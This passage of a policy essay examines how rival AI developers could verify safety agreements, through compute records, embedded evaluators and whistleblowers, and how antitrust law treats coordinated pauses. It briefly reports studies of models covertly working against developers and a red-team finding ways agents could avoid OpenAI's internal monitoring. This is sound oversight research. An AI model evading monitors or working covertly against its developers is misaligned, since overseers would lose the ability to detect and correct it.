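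Anyone who knows a site's capacity can estimate the most computation it could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they average 40% of that speed. The site could then perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's law on frontier AI applies, would occupy the whole site for about 29 days.

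Extending this kind of observation to more developers takes little extra work. One team of analysts can follow every company's releases and publish the results for all of them, and a chip maker's sales records cover many buyers at once. The amount of work depends more on the number of sites than on the number of companies. Rented computing is a weak point because the company that buys the chips may not be the one that trains on them, so inspectors would also need records from cloud providers.

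### Records of computing use

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and influential system for checking rules on large training runs. It was meant to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips to break agreed rules, while keeping developers' models and data confidential. The system has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
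2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how it produced those weights.
3. Monitors follow chips through the supply chain, so that no one can build up a large untracked stock.

An inspector could check a random sample of a company's chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The required sample size depends on the share of chips used and hardly at all on the total, so a very large developer need not take more work to inspect than a medium-sized one. But each developer needs its own sample, so inspecting six would take about twice as much work as inspecting three.

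Inspectors don't need complete records to rule out a very large run. If they could account for 95% of the work at the 100,000-chip site, the unexplained 5% would take 19 months to add up to 10²⁶ operations. At a site with a million chips, it would take only two months. A size limit is therefore easier to police when it is high relative to the computing power a company owns.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends this approach to six layers of verification, which include features built into chips, devices outside them and methods that rely on people. It analyses options such as taps on data-centre networks, sensors that help to account for computing use, and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a job to check whether the developer described it truthfully. If a company divided its record of a run into 10,000 segments and 5% of them were false, rerunning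 100 segments at random would add 1% to the computing used and have a 99% chance of including a false one. The rerun has to reproduce the original results closely enough to compare, which can be difficult because AI chips may give slightly different answers each time they do the same calculation.

Both proposals were written for governments. Developers that wanted an agreement within months would probably have to start with their ordinary job logs, which already record who used which chips and when. An inspector with continuous access to accurate logs could notice an oversized run within days. Proving that the logs were complete would be harder, which is why Shavit wanted evidence from the chips themselves.

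Even perfect records of computing use would not show how capable a model was. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, then after two years a company could stay within a fixed limit and still build a model that would once have required eight times that limit. Such records are therefore much better for verifying a promise about the size of training runs than a promise about the pace of progress.

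### Evaluators inside the company

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would use their employee-like access to check a company's safety commitments, examine its training methods and report incidents. They could also read logs and internal test results that the public cannot see.

Anthropic's arrangement began in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in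 early discussions with other organisations.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.

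Limits of this kind are reasonable for a scientific study, but they make breaches harder to find. An evaluator with access to one training run is unlikely to discover a second run that the company has not mentioned. Employee-like access is more useful because evaluators can follow up on anything unexpected, if the company does not refuse too many of their requests.

### Are they like bank supervisors?

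Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

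The most serious objection is that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. Examiners can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can only publish its findings, and a developer can end the arrangement. Publication may still be enough for an agreement between developers, because the other parties can respond to what METR reports. It would help if they agreed in advance to treat excluding an evaluator as a breach, since a company with something to hide would then gain little by excluding one.

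Access and authority don't guarantee effective oversight either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had failed to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

National banks pay fees to their federal supervisor, but the fees are compulsory, and a bank cannot switch to a more lenient supervisor while it keeps its national charter. A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator has more influence over it than a bank has over its supervisor. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which gives it some protection from pressure by any one developer. By contrast,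 Goodfire's work for OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to back independent evaluators by 15 December, including who should fund them.

### What have reviewers been able to establish?

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much the means of detecting a breach depend on access. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees as well as public evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, under terms that predated the new access. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer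 did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

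An outside reviewer with a company's internal documents can test the company's reasoning and find places where its public account is too favourable. Such a review might show that a safety argument was weak, but it would probably not uncover a secret training run, because the reviewer cannot establish that the documents are complete.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided internal training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and time with researchers, but could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most employees, which outsiders cannot learn from public launches.

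Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other plausible assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

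Judging by these figures, a limit on how fast developers improve their models would be hard to verify. If developers had promised not to exceed twice the earlier pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying, even after eleven weeks inside the company. METR could much more easily check a ban on using a new model for research during its first 14 days, because access logs would record when researchers began to use it.

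Private access revealed a difference in how Anthropic described its own speed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", but in the private version it called it plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

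That review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. In the earlier illustration of detection lag, six developers could tolerate only about four months between a breach and the response to it. Evaluators who are always present could work faster, but only if they can raise an alarm before they finish a full report.

Narrow questions have produced clearer answers, and a small team can settle some of them, such as whether a monitor covers a particular kind of run. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways they found that an agent could avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its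 most capable models.

### Reporting compliance without revealing secrets

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were meant to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". The worry is reasonable, because a safety audit that helped rivals go faster would defeat its own purpose. But the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement, in METR's words, "much more than would be ideal".

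An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by answering a question the parties have agreed on beforehand. To check the 14-day wait, for example, an auditor would compare when training ended with when researchers first used the model to improve its successors. The auditor could then publish that the company complied, that it did not, or that the auditor could not tell. Rivals would learn nothing about how the model works. For a limit on training size, the auditor could report that every run was below the limit without giving the size of any of them.

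Developers would want some assurance that nobody had altered a company's logs before the auditor arrived. The company could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code computed from their contents. The code reveals practically nothing about those contents, but editing the logs would change it, so an auditor who later reads them can check that they still match. The auditor would also have to compare the logs with power use or evidence from the chips, because a matching fingerprint doesn't show that they were accurate when the company deposited it.

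A verdict on the pace of progress is harder to give without revealing secrets. If competitors hear that one company's research has doubled in speed, they learn that such a gain is possible, and from a persuasive explanation they would also learn where it came from. This is another reason to prefer rules about dates, tests or specific uses of AI.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She says evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, so that competitors could learn from one another's methods and outside scientists could judge how well evaluators had done their work. She adds that private sharing of evidence between companies has been tried and is very difficult.

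Her argument applies most strongly to judgements about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A short verdict on a narrow rule needs less published evidence, especially if a second auditor has seen the same records. METR also limits the damage from redactions by stating whether they removed anything important to its conclusions and describing in general terms the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

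### Testing one another, or sharing an evaluator

Developers can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, and they can test a released model through the same service that customers use. They might notice a missing safeguard within days. But they would learn little about how the developer trained the model or used it internally, and the developer could dismiss a competitor's finding as self-interested.

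A shared evaluator needs fewer tests than developers testing one another, and is easier to trust with internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. If the four had tested one another instead, they would have needed twelve assessments, each giving a competitor access to unreleased models.

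| Developers | Assessments by one shared evaluator | Assessments if each developer tests every other | Embedded staff, at six per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 | 96 |

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to embedding evaluators. If each cost $500,000 a year, 36 evaluators across six developers would cost $18 million a year. Qualified evaluators are scarcer, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already turned to the same organisation. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they examine. She also warned that results are difficult to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, which is an argument for having one evaluator cover several companies.

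An evaluator that works with every developer holds confidential information about all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Each additional developer would make such an organisation a more attractive target. Separate teams and computer systems for each developer would reduce the damage from a theft but make it harder to compare developers.

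### What insiders can disclose

Employees may know about a breach on the day it happens, and the other developers can hear about it from them at almost no expense. Employees can also explain what records leave unclear, such as whether a run was an experiment or the start of a new model. But they may lose their jobs for speaking up, so nobody can rely on them to disclose a breach in time.

A breach could come to light when employees change jobs. California does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer there can leave one developer for another. New colleagues may gather from the engineer that the former employer has changed direction. But the engineer still has a duty to protect trade secrets, and a company that hired someone to learn about a rival's training runs could be sued. Staff moves are therefore more likely to raise suspicions than to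 supply evidence that other developers could act on. Exit terms can also keep former employees from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It abandoned the practice after Vox reported it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some insiders legal protection. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

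These protections only partly cover employees who report a secret breach of a safety agreement. The engineer running a forbidden training job may not be responsible for managing safety risks, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. The act also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so employees have a stronger claim to protection if the promise they report broken is written into a framework. A breach of a private understanding between competitors might not violate any law. The act does not list rival developers, journalists or outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to.

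A dispute at OpenAI has shown how much contact with evaluators can matter. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

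The three researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even if the company had good grounds. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, signed about five weeks later, also bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the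 refusal limits its conclusions.

To help insiders police an agreement, developers could give staff a written right to report suspected breaches directly to the embedded evaluators, and specify which confidential details a report may include. An evaluator could then look for the relevant logs without naming the employee or passing the details to a competitor.

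## What does antitrust law allow competing AI developers to agree?

Rivals can violate the law by making a private agreement, even if breaking it might be legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, according to FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1*. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for flagrant offences such as price-fixing, so AI developers have more reason to worry about civil suits. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all bring civil suits, and customers can recover three times their losses.

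Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts mostly use one of two standards to decide what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without asking whether it had a good justification. They typically apply this rule to agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

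Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefit. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show how it helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that something less restrictive would have helped as much. Plaintiffs often fail at the first step, so the choice of standard can decide a case.

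### Matching a rival without agreeing

A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1, even if it does so because a rival has. The case usually cited for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), which concerned the cigarette industry, then dominated by six firms. One of them, Liggett, had introduced cheap generic cigarettes and sued after Brown & Williamson undercut it. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to push generic prices up, and would recover the money when all six firms went back to keeping prices high without any agreement.

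The Court found too little evidence of this, and described tacit collusion in passing as "not in itself unlawful". According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, a plaintiff needs further evidence that the competitors agreed. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI read about Anthropic's 14-day wait and independently decided to wait 14 days too, neither company would have broken the law.

Competitors can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for tickets. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the manager had asked the others and that the plan needed all of them to take part.

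Courts also look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Many leaders of AI developers have said that no company can slow down alone. If several developers slow down anyway, a plaintiff can quote those statements as a reason to infer an agreement. They would then need another explanation, such as fear of liability for an accident or a wish to attract staff. Anthropic can defend its delays relatively easily because it announced them without a matching promise from any rival.

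Even an invitation that nobody accepts can be legally risky. In 2006, the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a public call with analysts to invite its only American rival to end a price war. The FTC did not allege that the rival had agreed, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's offer in June 2026 to pause if other developers verifiably did so has a similar form, though it concerned safety, not prices. The FTC brought the Valassis case under the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs cannot use.

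### Why a pact to limit output is so suspect

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down limits American colleges had set on how many of their football games could be televised. It called price-fixing and limits on output prime examples of what Congress meant the Sherman Act to prevent. The Court nevertheless used the rule of reason, because colleges cannot offer football without agreeing on some rules, such as the size of the field. The colleges still lost because they could play one another without limiting televised games.

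AI developers could use the football argument to defend common tests, which resemble the rules of a game. The argument fits a pause poorly, because developers can sell models without agreeing to pause.

Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants may argue that their agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition is harmful. A safety rating that helped customers compare models might therefore be lawful, but developers who agreed to pause to protect the public from the race between them would have to make the argument the Court rejected.

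Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry. No precedent guarantees leniency for AI, but he says courts might grant it because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers of any developer.

Calling a pause a research partnership would not remove the antitrust problem either. American Airlines argued that its alliance with JetBlue was a joint venture, but a federal appeals court looked at the deal's terms and effects instead of its label, according to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*. The trial court had found that the alliance reduced output without helping competition. Good intentions would not protect an agreement on prices. Felstead warns that if two developers set a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford safety research, a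 court could condemn the agreement under the per se rule.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
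4. Researchers investigate the danger and prepare safeguards.
5. Each developer resumes once its models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to put this into practice, and Felstead has assessed the legal risk of each. In voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and stop only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here as long as the developers have no understanding with each other about pausing. But Felstead noted in 2026 that a lone pause achieves little, and if several developers each paused voluntarily, none could be sure that the others would stay paused.

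Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures, and to stop specified work until the models are safe enough. Felstead considers the antitrust risk substantial because the parties would be agreeing to curtail research and the supply of models. A court could treat the contract as a bare restriction of output and apply the per se rule.

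Developers could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test all their models. A developer would have to stop when the auditor reported a failure in any of its own or a rival's models. Felstead calls this version more defensible, but one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output. An independent auditor applying objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.

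Separate contracts may offer less protection than they seem to. Five publishers each signed their own contract with Apple to sell electronic books, but in 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among them to raise prices. A court could similarly infer an agreement among AI developers if each signed with the auditor only because it knew the others would.

In the remaining version that Alaga and Schuett describe, a law requires developers to pause. Obeying such a law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

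In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a careful rival instead of competing with it, which could turn a unilateral pause into an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the rival would presumably have to consent to its help. Once the two had worked out the details, a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

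### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

Felstead's most important observation is that a pause needs the same features that a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. The table shows how a plaintiff could use them.

| Feature | How it helps the pause | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer can expect the others to stop | It is the agreement |
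| Notification | Everyone knows when to stop | It shows that one developer's test result changed what its rivals produced |
| Verification | The others discover a secret breach | It shows that the parties did not regard their decisions as independent |
| Penalties | A breach no longer pays | They show that each party was under an obligation to the others |

Developers in a verified pause would have to create the kind of evidence that members of an illegal cartel try to avoid keeping, and give it to outsiders. They could reduce their legal risk by dropping these features and only watching one another, but in experiments, groups of four or more rarely managed to cooperate that way.

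Antitrust law may deter developers even from agreements that a court would find lawful. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Felstead suggests that these risks may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The companies may have had other reasons, such as protecting their unreleased models, which are trade secrets.

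### Two cases against carmakers

Regulators in the United States and Europe have prosecuted companies for jointly slowing down a technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed to share patents without royalties and to introduce devices only on a common date. According to the government, they agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models to install a device that captured engine fumes, though they could have installed it nationwide a year earlier.

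The companies settled that autumn without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from sharing confidential research on those controls. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the case is a weak precedent, but it shows that the government regarded a joint delay in research as an antitrust offence.

The European case ended in a formal decision in July 2021, when the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and shared estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so.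 The companies admitted their part and settled. Volkswagen and BMW paid fines totalling €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It acted under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Article 101 lists agreements that limit technical development or investment among its examples, so it describes a pause more directly than the Sherman Act does. It also covers American companies if their agreement affects competition in Europe.

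A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. Companies engage in one when they knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. In 2009, the EU's highest court ruled that a single meeting could be enough, in a case where five Dutch mobile operators had met. But companies may adapt independently to what their competitors do.

Article 101 has an exception that could help AI developers. It allows an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Developers could argue that safer models are a form of technical progress, which is easier than persuading an American court that competition is dangerous. They would have to prove that their agreement met all four conditions.

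Both groups of carmakers delayed technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would delay technology that might endanger it. That difference could well influence which cases regulators bring. It may matter less in an American court, because the engineers lost despite claiming to protect the public.

### What developers can probably do together

The Commission also told the German carmakers that they could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss its quality, and jointly develop software to control the dose. AI developers similarly face fairly low antitrust risk when they share reports of misuse, build testing tools together or agree on how to describe a test result, because none of these activities limits what a company may develop or sell. The risk rises if they also exchange release dates or plans for new products, because rivals could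 use that information to avoid competing.

Courts usually judge common standards under the rule of reason, but companies can misuse them. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit, and they won by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying protected from antitrust law. If the three developers planning a standards body wrote tests that only their own models could pass, an excluded rival might bring a similar claim.

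Competitors may generally petition the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. Six developers that could not agree on a speed limit without legal risk could therefore ask Congress to impose one on all of them. Informal approval from officials is not reliable protection. In 1940, oil companies argued that the government had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this, even if true, would not have given them immunity. President Trump's praise for the White House accord would probably not protect its signatories either, although the accord does not limit output.

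### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

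The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes a subscription worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

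According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

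*Interstate Circuit* gives this theory some support, because the Court was willing to infer an agreement from an invitation and what followed. But the film distributors had carried out a specific plan, while the AI companies had endorsed a general idea, and Anthropic had committed only to admitting outside evaluators. A company may also ask for a waiver out of caution rather than guilt, because it is unsure whether a conversation is lawful. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact between rivals, but it did not mention SpaceXAI, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

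The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. In a hypothetical case, if a slowdown reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5%, or $1, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million over a year, and the court would triple that to $360 million. Proving the 5% reduction would be hard because nobody can observe how good the models would have been without an agreement.

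The plaintiffs have asked for triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction. The injunction could matter more than the money if it barred the companies from coordinating their pace. The case was two days old when Stan described it, and no court had examined the allegations. Defendants usually first ask the judge to dismiss such a case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs would then have to point to facts that suggest an agreement, since parallel conduct alone is not enough.

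### How the number of developers enters the law

A conspiracy under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires at least two separate companies. Google and Google DeepMind would count as one, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns.

In a price-fixing suit, a small number of firms can be evidence for either side. Four mobile carriers with 90% of the American market for text messages were sued over a price increase. In 2010, an appeals court let the suit proceed, partly because such a small group could easily agree on prices and notice cheating. In 2015, after the plaintiffs had gathered their evidence, the same court ruled for the carriers. It reasoned that so few firms could have raised prices together just by watching one another, which is legal.

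If three or four AI developers slowed down at the same time, they could offer the carriers' defence that they had coordinated without talking. That defence would be much less plausible from sixteen developers, because few people would believe that so many could coordinate this way. The law therefore leaves some room for the tacit cooperation that very small groups can manage, but little for the open negotiation that larger groups need.

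Under the rule of reason, courts also consider how much of the market the parties control. The FTC and the Justice Department offered two "safety zones" in their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The agencies would rarely challenge companies that together had no more than 20% of a market, or a research partnership that left at least three other capable and independent research efforts. If six developers were at the frontier, at most three could have worked together within the second limit. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so an agreement to pause would probably not have qualified.

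An agreement that leaves out strong rivals is therefore easier to defend, but those rivals can also undo a pause. An agreement that includes every frontier developer would slow frontier development more reliably, but it would be the hardest to justify in Europe, where an agreement must preserve competition for a substantial part of the products.

Adding members to an agreement doesn't reduce each member's potential liability in a US court. Every company in an antitrust conspiracy can be liable for the entire tripled loss, and it cannot make the others pay their share. In the hypothetical example above, a developer with 10% of the subscribers could owe the full $360 million. A small developer may have good legal reasons to stay out of an agreement that the largest companies could afford to defend.

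## Should AI developers get an antitrust exemption for safety agreements?

An antitrust exemption would let AI developers negotiate safety agreements openly, which groups of four or more seem to need. But most of what would help three companies keep such an agreement would also help them fix prices or shut out new competitors. They would meet regularly, know something of one another's plans, and have an auditor to catch anyone who broke the rules. For example, a company that knows its rivals will release nothing for three months can keep its own prices up until then.

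Developers can profit simply by delaying new models. Suppose three developers together take in $10 billion a quarter, and new models normally force their prices down by 10% each quarter. If they agreed to skip one round of releases, they would keep about $1 billion in revenue that they would otherwise have lost, as long as outsiders did not take their customers. Members would have less reason to leave such an agreement than one that cost them money. But a cartel would choose the same kind of agreement, and customers would pay the same prices whether the motive was safety or profit.

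### Does permitted cooperation turn into collusion?

The best evidence comes from joint research. Since 1984, American companies that register a joint research venture with the government have faced smaller antitrust damages. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) used these registrations to test whether members later colluded in selling their products.

The researchers could not observe collusion directly, so they looked at market shares. Research that lowers costs for a joint venture's members should help them win customers from outsiders. Collusion should have the opposite effect, because companies that hold back output to raise prices lose business to those that don't. After correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to join a venture, the researchers found signs of collusion in large networks of direct competitors that belonged to several ventures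 at once. Ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make their members more efficient.

AI developers look more like the first group. They compete directly, and several already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, the White House accord and the planned standards body. But regulators could not easily apply the same test to a pause, because members that honestly slowed down would also lose customers to outsiders.

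In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky (2022) studied a 1993 Justice Department policy change that made it easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by confessing. The change made collusion riskier without making joint research less useful. Companies then became less likely to join research ventures, so some had probably been joining partly to collude.

In Fonseca and Normann's price-setting experiment, talking raised prices most in groups of four, and those groups' prices stayed fairly high after they had to stop talking. An exemption for three or four developers might therefore harm customers more than an exemption for two, and the harm could continue after the exemption ended. But the players could discuss prices, which no proposed exemption would allow.

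### Who wants an exemption, and who objects?

In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination that would help with pacing "legally challenging", said they would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The two may have meant different kinds of cooperation, since sharing reports of misuse carries much less legal risk than jointly limiting development. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

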